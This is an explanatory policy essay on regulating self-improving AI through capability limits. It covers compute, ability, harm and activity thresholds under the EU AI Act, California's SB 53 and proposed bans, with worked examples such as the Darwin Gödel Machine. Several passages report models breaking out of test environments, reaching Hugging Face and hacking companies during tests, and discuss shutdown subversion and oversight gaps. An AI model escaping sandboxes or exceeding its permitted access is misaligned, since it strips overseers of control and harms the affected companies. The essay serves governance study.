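# Capability limits for self-improving AI: how regulators could set them, and why the lines are hard to draw

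## What a capability envelope is and what kinds of self-improvement it would bound

A capability envelope specifies which abilities an AI system may have, and at what levels, even as the system changes. The idea applies to regulating self-improving AI, meaning systems that alter their own code, memory or trained parameters, or that help build the models that replace them. The phrase is only descriptive. Laws and bills use terms such as thresholds, substantial modifications or bounds on growth, each of which covers part of what an envelope would have to do.

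A capability envelope is an attempt to approve a range of systems instead of a single version. Approving a single version works when the product stays the same. A regulator examines it, the maker sells copies, and any new design needs a new examination. Software updates already strain this arrangement, but a person decides to make an ordinary update, and a regulator can require that person to ask first. There may be no such person when a system changes itself. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain describes the process as asking an AI to create a better AI, then asking the new AI to do the same, and so on. Zittrain adds that each generation might also refine the definition of "better", so systems a few generations later could be quite different from the first. A regulator who had examined the first system would then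 know little about the fifth.

### Basic terms, and how far the aircraft comparison goes

Capability here means what a system can do when someone seriously tries to get it to, even if it normally doesn't. A model that refuses questions about nerve agents but answers them after a clever prompt or a little extra training has the capability to answer them. On this definition, teaching a model to refuse doesn't change its capability, though it may well reduce the risk. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test, through prompting, tools or further training.

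A restricted domain is a field, such as weapons biology or cyberattack, in which a rule limits or forbids capability. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability within a domain that triggers duties or a prohibition when a system reaches it. Because abilities are hard to describe and test, some rules use a compute threshold, which is a number of training operations used as a proxy for capability. Most of these rules are meant for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

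The closest familiar analogy is an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which engineers and test pilots have shown that it flies safely. Test pilots widen the envelope in small steps, and later pilots stay inside it, using instruments that show where they are. A capability regime would ideally include a range of capabilities shown to be safe, a careful process for widening that range, and live measurements of where a system is relative to it.

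Regulators mostly can't define a capability envelope for AI the way engineers define one for an aircraft. An aircraft's limits are few, physical and measurable, and designers know before the first flight which quantities matter. Nobody has such a list for AI. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI has lost the stable, well-understood limitations it had until about a decade ago, when anyone could name simple tasks that machines did badly, such as identifying an object in an image. Karnofsky adds that it now seems difficult to create a benchmark that lasts at all. Testers also have no instrument that measures capability directly in a running system. They have to set tasks, and the score depends on how hard they try to get the system to perform well.

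The comparison fails in another way that I think matters more.

When an aircraft leaves its flight envelope, it stalls or breaks and the pilot knows at once, but an AI system that leaves its capability envelope works better than the rule allows and may look entirely normal.

### What can change, from least to most

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own weights, code, tools, memory or training process. Some of these changes go much deeper than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. The levels below are based on what the system improves, and the last is a successor model.

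The shallowest kind of self-improvement is a change to an agent's memory or prompts. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools to pursue a goal. It can keep notes from earlier tasks or edit its own standing instructions, and people can read and delete these changes. The benefit is uncertain. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, procedure documents written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, but documents written by language models gave no measurable gain until they were refined further.

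The next layer is the tools and surrounding code, which researchers call the harness or scaffolding. It controls which files the model sees, which commands it can run, how often it retries and when it stops. Changes to this layer can improve performance a lot. *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that a system named ELITE went from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, without any change to its base model.

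At a deeper level, a model can help change its own weights, the numbers it learns in training. It can generate training data and learn from the examples that pass some check, and companies already use this method. Having a model edit its weights directly is newer. 虎嗅网 describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion parameters rewrote some of its own weights, gained 6.6 points on mathematics problems it had not seen, and kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or were damaged, so this is early evidence for one method at one size.

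A system can also change the training process: the data, the recipe, and the rule for deciding which runs to keep. The fullest case in the survey is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole post-training loop of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model after its main training run. The system scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the top human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, it detected that its internal measure of progress no longer tracked the external score and changed its search in response. However, people had fixed the objective and the range of options.

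The last step is building a whole successor. An *Economist* article of June 2026, republished by Hindustan Times as *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, said that no model could build its own successor, but that large models could build smaller ones on their own and other large ones with human help.

These changes are ordered by depth, but deeper changes are not necessarily more dangerous, because a shallow change can spread further than a deep one. Chen and colleagues point out that a mistake in a single answer disappears when the task ends, and that developers can roll back a bad weight update, whereas a corrupted skill in a library that many agents share will spread.

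A model will often do better on a problem when given more time, without any lasting change to the model. A non-model gain is a rise in capability that comes from more running time, better surrounding software or added resources, with no new base model. A rule that counted only changes to weights would miss such gains, and would have missed ELITE's 25 points too. An envelope drawn around capability should in principle catch both, provided the testers use the same time and software that real users will have.

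### Assisted development and the closed loop

In AI-assisted development, people use AI to help build better AI but still make the decisions. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement, and the successor does the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement in nearly the same way. It places this stage at the end of a sequence that began with engineers copying snippets from a chatbot and has reached agents that delegate hours of work to other agents.

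There is a lot of room between AI-assisted development and full recursive self-improvement. Building a frontier model takes theorists, programmers, systems engineers, people who find or negotiate for data, and safety teams. The Hindustan Times article notes that full recursive self-improvement requires automating every one of their tasks. A company might automate nine-tenths of the work and still be doing very fast AI-assisted development.

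Chen and colleagues' second question is who checks the improvement. A person may review every change, or an automatic signal such as a test suite may check each change while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Chen and colleagues also separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it can also change the standard. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind.

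That distinction matters for envelopes because an envelope is a fixed outside standard. It can bound a system at any of the levels above as long as the system can't change the test that defines the limit, since changing the test would change the limit.

### A worked example: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is old by this field's standards, but it shows the mechanics of self-modification better than most later systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible for realistic AI systems, so the team replaced proof with testing.

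The machine begins with a single coding agent: a frozen language model with one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes like this:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The result is a child agent.
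3. The program tries the child on 10 coding tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and tests those that can on more. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, the most promising agents faced 200 tasks.
4. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive. The program discards the others.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were mundane. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single string, and to make several attempts and have a second model choose among them.

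Two comparisons suggest that the self-modification contributed to the agent's improvement. When the team had the original agent make all the changes, gains came early and then tapered off. When the team dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, one bad change made every later improvement harder.

Transfer results from Zhang and colleagues show why such a system is hard to bound. They took the agent that had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and replaced that model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model scored 19.0% in the original agent and 59.5% in the evolved one. An evaluator who had tested it only with the plain tools would have underestimated its score by about 40 points, even though its weights were the same in both agents. A falling score is also weak evidence that a lineage has stopped improving, because in the line of descent that led to the best agent,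 a child scored below its parent twice, at rounds 4 and 56.

The machine could not change its language model, which stayed frozen. Nor could it change the process that picked parent agents and kept the archive, because that process lay outside the code that agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues left changes to both for future work, and acknowledged that the capabilities of the underlying model limited the whole system.

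Their safety discussion is longer than was usual for such papers. They ran every agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with strict time limits and limited network access, restricted the changes to Python code, and kept the full lineage so that people could trace and undo any modification. They found no harmful behaviour. They also warned that a loop which optimises a benchmark may, with each generation, worsen whatever the benchmark doesn't measure, and that the code may become too tangled for people to follow. One of their suggestions was to include a part that the system can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it.

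Those were sensible precautions for a coding agent of 2025, but nothing in the loop set an upper limit on ability. The condition for entering the archive set only a minimum, which a child agent had to meet to continue.

### What has followed

Researchers have since varied several of the parts that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the procedure an agent uses to propose and apply changes to itself can also be edited. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Chen and colleagues discuss, agents evolve together with the evaluators that test them.

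Each of these is a research system. Chen and colleagues found few closed loops in any category, and the fewest in automated research. The closed loop they consider most consequential is a system that rewrites its own definition of "better". Their collection is a sample sorted by one person, and it covers the leading laboratories' practice only where they have published it. It is a good guide to the open literature but a weaker guide to the places where an envelope would matter most.

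The evidence that laboratories do publish suggests heavy automation under human direction. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. By August it led 26% of the company's AI research and development, working from a high-level prompt under supervision, and was fully autonomous in none of it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy, according to the September instalment of the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The November instalment reports that agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So in most of the systems an envelope would have to bound today, AI does much of the work and people choose its direction.

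### The parts of an envelope regime

Any such regime needs a written limit precise enough that two honest people would usually agree on whether a system had crossed it. It also needs a test with enough elicitation that a pass is good evidence the system is within the limit. In the United States, the government body that tests models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Chen and colleagues found almost no technical literature on how to show that a training loop is not improving itself past a threshold, and they call this the field's most underpopulated niche.

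Testing once isn't enough for a system that changes, so it also needs a modification gate, which accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine had one, but it checked for the wrong thing from a regulator's point of view. Guardrails such as sandboxes, monitors and access controls keep the running system within its limits between checks, and the system must not be able to edit them.

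The speed of self-improvement needs a separate limit, because a check that takes a month cannot keep up with a system that changes every hour. One such limit is a waiting period during which developers may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Someone must also have the authority to revise the limits, because benchmarks become outdated, abilities that nobody listed turn out to matter, and a limit that suited one year's models may block harmless ones the next year or let dangerous ones through.

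## Five ways a rule can state the limit

A limit has to be based on something an official can check. Current laws and proposals use five things: the computation used to develop a model, its ability in a particular field, the harm it might do, its general ability, and the activity people use it for. The choice matters for self-improving systems because only some of these change when a system rewrites itself.

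### Compute

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that could do harm on a very large scale. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a policy archive, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers may exceed either threshold, but they then take on duties to assess, manage and report risks.

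A standard rule of thumb shows how big these numbers are. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of a word in the training text):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations. That is about 27% of the EU figure and 2.7% of the Californian one.

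To apply the rule, a regulator needs that sum and some way to check it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the EU figure or they expect it to, and must include their estimate and method. Estimating and checking compute is much easier than measuring ability, because a developer knows the compute budget for a training run before it starts, and a run of this size needs chips and electricity that are hard to hide. SB 53 requires officials to review its terms every year from 2027 and gives them criteria for a good definition. Developers should be able to apply it before training begins, it should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria.

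The Commission also chose to count operations because it concluded that models' abilities and uses vary too much for anyone to list precisely. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission reached this conclusion when it had to decide which models are general-purpose.

The proxy is useful only to the extent that training computation predicts ability. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this link was weakening. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For several years a model's error at that task fell at a predictable rate as developers added data and computation, so an official who knew the inputs could roughly forecast the result. Reasoning models weakened this link in two ways. They work through a problem at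 length before they answer, so part of their ability comes from computation after training, which a training count leaves out. Developers also improve them with worked solutions generated by earlier models, which can raise ability without a bigger pretraining run. Caputo thought the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would need quite a broad reading to cover these sources of ability.

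SB 53, which came eight months later, fixes part of this. It counts operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any other material modification by the developer. It doesn't mention operations used to run the model or to generate the data it learns from.

Caputo also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits for lack of text to learn from. Other researchers disputed that at the time, but the legal argument requires only that there be a second route to high ability that the count misses. If there is one, a line at 10^25 still identifies the largest developers fairly well, but it is no longer good evidence that the models below it are weak.

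The EU rule allows exceptions in both directions. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. It must update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a cutoff to decide whom to examine. The EU's AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

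### A described level of ability

A rule can instead describe the ability that worries regulators. One of SB 53's definitions includes a fairly clear example, a model that gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This specifies both a restricted domain and a level of ability within it.

The EU's equivalent is vaguer. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. The line rises as those models improve, so a model above it one year can be below it two years later without becoming any less dangerous. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for what regulators don't know about these models.

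Applying a capability threshold requires testing the model, and the threshold's wording leaves the tester a lot to decide. An "expert" could be a graduate student or someone who has spent a career in a weapons programme. "Assistance" could mean correcting one mistake in a procedure or guiding a beginner through the whole of it. Two careful testers could interpret these terms differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. SB 53 mostly leaves the problem to the companies. Each large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must define its own thresholds, publish them in a safety framework and comply with that framework. Some of these frameworks also set thresholds for the ability to do AI research, which need separate treatment.

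A more serious problem is that a system can change after the test. If a regulator had certified the Darwin Gödel Machine with its original tools, the certificate would soon have applied only to an earlier version, because the system modified its own tools.

Regulators must also decide which models to test. Caputo points out that the AI Act doesn't settle whether every general-purpose model should be evaluated for systemic risk. Nobody has the staff to evaluate them all, so officials will probably use compute to choose. The capability rule would then miss the same models that a compute rule misses.

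### Harm

SB 53 is built around a third kind of limit, which it calls "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving the kind of weapons assistance described above;
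- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the types of conduct as if any one of them were enough to make a risk catastrophic. The statute requires both the casualty figure and one of the types of conduct, so an escape that could not foreseeably hurt people on that scale does not qualify.

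The casualty figure was a political choice. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. No technical difference in AI explains the change from 100 to 50.

An outcome limit is attractive because it refers to the harm people care about, and it doesn't go out of date when a benchmark does. But officials can't observe a risk of 50 deaths, only a company's forecast of that risk or the deaths themselves. California collects both sorts of evidence. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent danger to life.

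Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to judge even in hindsight. If one developer puts the yearly risk at one in a thousand and another at one in twenty, both expect a year without a disaster, so such a year does little to show whose estimate is better. A regulator who suspects a forecast is too low has little evidence to challenge it with except another forecast.

The phrase "single incident" leaves another gap. Suppose an agent steals $20 million from each of 100 companies over a year. The damage totals $2 billion, but it would meet the definition only if a court treated the thefts as one incident rather than a hundred.

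### General ability

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, says the bill would also ban systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Under the summary, a new federal agency would instead supervise the removal of such abilities.

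The penalties are up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, but the published wording doesn't make clear exactly where the line is. The human used for comparison could be a typical adult, a competent professional in each field, or the best person alive. "A broad range" could be ten kinds of task or nearly all of them. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill may ban products already on sale if the comparison is with a typical adult, or nothing that exists if it is with the best expert in every field. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, described superintelligence more narrowly by adding long autonomous operation and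 the potential for self-modification, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

The phrase "can easily be modified" deserves more attention than it has had. It is the only phrase quoted so far that covers what a system could become as well as what it is, and what it could become is the right thing to worry about with self-improving systems. For example, a developer could not escape the ban by shipping a powerful model inside deliberately limited software.

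The clause is hard to apply for the same reason. A regulator would have to test both the system and anything it could easily be turned into, and "easily" has no agreed measure. Fine-tuning a model for a weekend on rented chips is easy for a skilled engineer but impossible for most people. Swapping in better tools may be easy only after someone has spent two weeks finding them. The clause would be easier to apply if it set a budget, for example by requiring that a skilled team with the model and a stated amount of money and time could not make it exceed the limit. Testers could then try to do so, although a failed attempt would show only that this particular team didn't manage it.

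### Activity

The remaining approach restricts what people do with a system, however capable it is. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, includes a prohibition headed "No AIs Improving AIs". Under it, AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", with particular concern for systems that people did not write directly. The regulator could enforce this even against models below the proposal's compute thresholds, by withdrawing licences, deleting the system or prosecuting.

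To enforce an activity rule, an inspector would have to find out who did which piece of work, and would want to see code repositories, logs of agent runs and approval records. Any well-run laboratory has these, and an inspector can read them without anyone having to define intelligence. Unlike a test of ability, an activity rule can also apply before a dangerous ability has appeared.

Taken literally, though, the prohibition covers a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, would break it routinely. So would a student who used a chatbot to fix a bug in a photo-sorting program, or a bank that used one model to label training examples for a fraud detector.

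The literal version of the rule is too broad to enforce, and the obvious fix is to ban only autonomous improvement. The proposal elsewhere lists "autonomous self-improvement" among the capabilities to prohibit. This narrower rule would have to define meaningful human review, because otherwise a company could comply on paper by employing someone to click "approve" on each change. That definition is much harder to write than the heading suggests.

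The prohibition refers to *other* AI systems, so it arguably does not cover an agent that edits only its own tools, unless each edited version counts as a new system.

### One system under all five rules

The 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation took 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train. Its developer could place it in a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, where it rewrites its own tools and keeps the versions that work. After some weeks, it could be excellent at breaking into computer networks and still mediocre at everything else, even though its weights haven't changed.

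The compute rules in both places miss the model, and would still miss it if they counted the operations spent on the search. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a search that produced ten billion tokens would use about 6 × 10^20 operations. That is 1/4,500 of the operations used in training, too small a share to notice in the total. The Commission could designate the model anyway, but someone would first have to tell the Commission that it was worth examining. A narrowly specialized model may also fall short of a standard that compares it with the most advanced general models.

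A capability threshold for cyberattack catches it, provided that testers use the current tools. With the original tools the same model passes.

SB 53's outcome definition fits the danger well, since it lists unsupervised cyberattacks and $1 billion in damage is imaginable. But the definition applies only to frontier models, and this model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. An outcome rule with no compute threshold might cover it, if the developer made an honest and sufficiently pessimistic forecast.

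The general-ability ban doesn't cover the system, which is good only at hacking. The modification clause probably doesn't cover it either, since better hacking tools don't bring it close to human performance across many fields. If self-editing counts as improving an AI system, ControlAI's prohibition applies in the first week, before the system has learned to hack.

To see what else each rule sweeps in, imagine a twin that goes through the same loop and becomes excellent at tidying spreadsheets.

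| Form of limit | Catches the hacking system? | Harmless systems it also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (EU, SB 53) | No | Large general models with no special danger |
| Ability in a named field | Yes, if testers use its current tools | Few, mainly tools for defensive security work |
| Harm (SB 53) | No, because it is not a frontier model | Few |
| General ability (Sanders and Casar) | Probably not | Capable general assistants, on a low reading of "human" |
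| Activity (ControlAI) | Yes, if self-editing counts | The spreadsheet twin and much ordinary software work |

How a law combines these forms matters as much as which ones it picks. SB 53 requires a system to both exceed the compute line and pose a catastrophic risk, so it misses whatever either test misses. ControlAI's proposal instead includes prohibitions that apply above or below the compute line, so it picks up the false alarms of each test. For self-modifying systems, a more promising combination would use activity as the trigger and ability as the test. Once a system starts to edit its own tools or weights, its developer would have to test it in the restricted domains and repeat the test as it changes. The spreadsheet twin would undergo some testing and then continue operating. But many agents already edit their own notes and instructions, so the tests would have to be quick and easy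 to run, or the trigger would have to ignore trivial edits.

ControlAI's licensing scheme would make this hypothetical system more visible than present law does. It would require a licence for data centres that can run more than 10^17 operations per second. Training the model at that speed would take about ten months, so a centre that could train it in a month or two would need a licence and would have to know its customers. But the search for better tools needs far less hardware and could run almost anywhere once the weights exist.

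### Training, internal use or release

A rule must also specify whether the limit starts to apply at training, at use inside the company, or at release to outsiders. Product law has usually focused on release, which made sense when an unreleased product could harm only people in the laboratory. For AI that helps build AI, internal use matters most, because that is when the building happens. This stage can also last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

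SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. But the law also explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the developer must review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively in-house. The public would learn little about a self-improving system kept inside a Californian laboratory, but the state should receive a summary.

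The AI Act is less clear. It applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", and it has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that someone builds and uses only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service.

Pistillo argues that these exclusions are narrower than they look. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supply for a provider's "own use in the Union", so internal deployment can count. Under a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the law), a model also counts as on the market once its maker builds it into a system that is in service. For the scientific exemption, another recital distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. The Act defines neither, so Pistillo borrows from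 the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research includes scaling up production. By that analogy, a company that uses a model to build its next commercial model is doing product research, and the Act applies.

This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on which law one borrows from. Pistillo acknowledges that other scholars have looked to the EU's data protection regulation, which gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. Borrowing that meaning would exempt much more of a laboratory's activity. The words "in the Union" are another weak point, since much of the internal use that matters takes place in California. Pistillo has a separate argument for cases where people in the EU use a system's output.

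*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, and in September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three more. None of these incidents was a release in the usual sense. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who calls the AI Act "product legislation" and says experts have not settled what the AI Office can do about a model before its release.

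The Commission has given more than one answer. It told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of pretraining to retirement. In October an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Both statements can be true if the duties begin when pretraining starts and the penalties come only after an escape, but that would be odd for a law meant to make developers reduce the risk beforehand.

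Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules don't cover research, testing or development, and they regard this as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

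The Act's text seems to support Scannell on escapes themselves. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to access Hugging Face. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a provider plans in order to gather data. It therefore fits an accident badly, even one that puts an agent on another company's servers.

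The Commission may have a stronger case that doesn't depend on the escape. If a company was already using the model for its own work when the test went wrong, and Pistillo is right about internal deployment, the model was in service before it escaped. The case would depend on how each company used its model internally, and perhaps on where its staff were located. The AI Office has asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring, after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Faisal.

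The outcome will matter for self-improving systems even if neither company pays a fine. If the unnamed official's reading prevails, a model above the 10^25 line could spend months in a laboratory improving its own tools for breaking into networks, and the AI Office would have no power to intervene until the model had broken into a network that mattered to the European market.

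## Separating permitted domains from restricted ones

A rule that restricts some domains has to separate them from the permitted ones, which is easy for a machine with one function. A regulator can describe what an insulin pump may do in a page or two and treat anything else as a fault. But developers train a general model on an enormous range of text and tasks, and find out much of what it can do afterwards. To permit medicine and forbid weapons biology in such a model, a regulator has to divide abilities that the developer never built separately.

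### Dual use

A dual-use ability can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Software security is the clearest example. Before anyone can fix a flaw in a program, someone has to find it, and often has to write code that exploits it to prove that it matters. An attacker does the same work but doesn't fix the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it was pointed at, including several major encryption libraries. A rule against finding such flaws would leave them in place for someone else to find.

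Companies have mostly responded by choosing who gets the ability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected organisations, including more than 40 beyond its named partners, so that they could patch their own code before similar models became widely available. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). These decisions controlled access but didn't keep either model inside a capability envelope, because the models already had the ability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that signatories of an August letter on cyber defence predicted more attacks and more complicated ones within months.

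In biology, permitted and restricted work can involve the same questions. A vaccine researcher whose cell culture keeps dying may need the same answer as someone trying to grow a pathogen for a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models choose dangerous actions, picked its four risk domains partly because each had clear ethical boundaries between good and bad behaviour. A benchmark can select for that and leave out the murky cases. A regulator can't, and the boundary is usually much clearer for the final act than for the steps that lead to it. (Safety research and capability research overlap in a similar way, which causes trouble for any rule that tries to slow only one of them.)

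### Abilities that rise together

Even if officials could classify every task as permitted or restricted, the underlying skills might not remain separate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes multiple capabilities as increasingly improving together, and benchmark scores support this fairly strongly.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a snapshot of a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026, with scores on twelve benchmarks covering academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, instruction following and paid professional work. For the 96 model configurations with all twelve scores, Zhu measured how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked them, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.79, and every pair scored above 0. Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain the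 pattern of scores. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

Other work supports the same conclusion, though it adds less than it seems to. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its scores came from the operator of the leaderboard that Zhu used. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes earlier studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. The range from 0.56 to 0.79 is not good evidence of a rising trend, because each study used different models and tests.

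A correlation across models also doesn't show that training in one field causes improvement in another. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything because their developers improve many things at once. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to say how large the true drop is. None of the twelve benchmarks was designed to measure a restricted domain.

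Restricted domains themselves provide more direct evidence. Anthropic didn't train Mythos on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the model's hacking skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, all of which almost any rule would permit. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models released over 41 months and found that hazardous chemical and biological knowledge rose within all four model families. It's unlikely that the developers of all four were trying to teach it. So a rule that lets models improve at programming also lets them improve at hacking to some extent, unless developers can remove the restricted ability afterwards.

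There is, however, good evidence that models remain uneven. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment that gave this unevenness the name "jagged frontier". In it, 758 consultants with access to a model did much better on tasks the model could handle and worse on a similarly difficult task it couldn't. AI also remains weak at physical tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

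*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compared ability in each of 56 subjects with general ability. When each ability is treated as a direction, the typical subject is about 6 degrees from general ability, and the most divergent is nearly 50 degrees away. A regulator who assumed that ability in every subject moves with general ability would be right about most subjects and badly wrong about a few.

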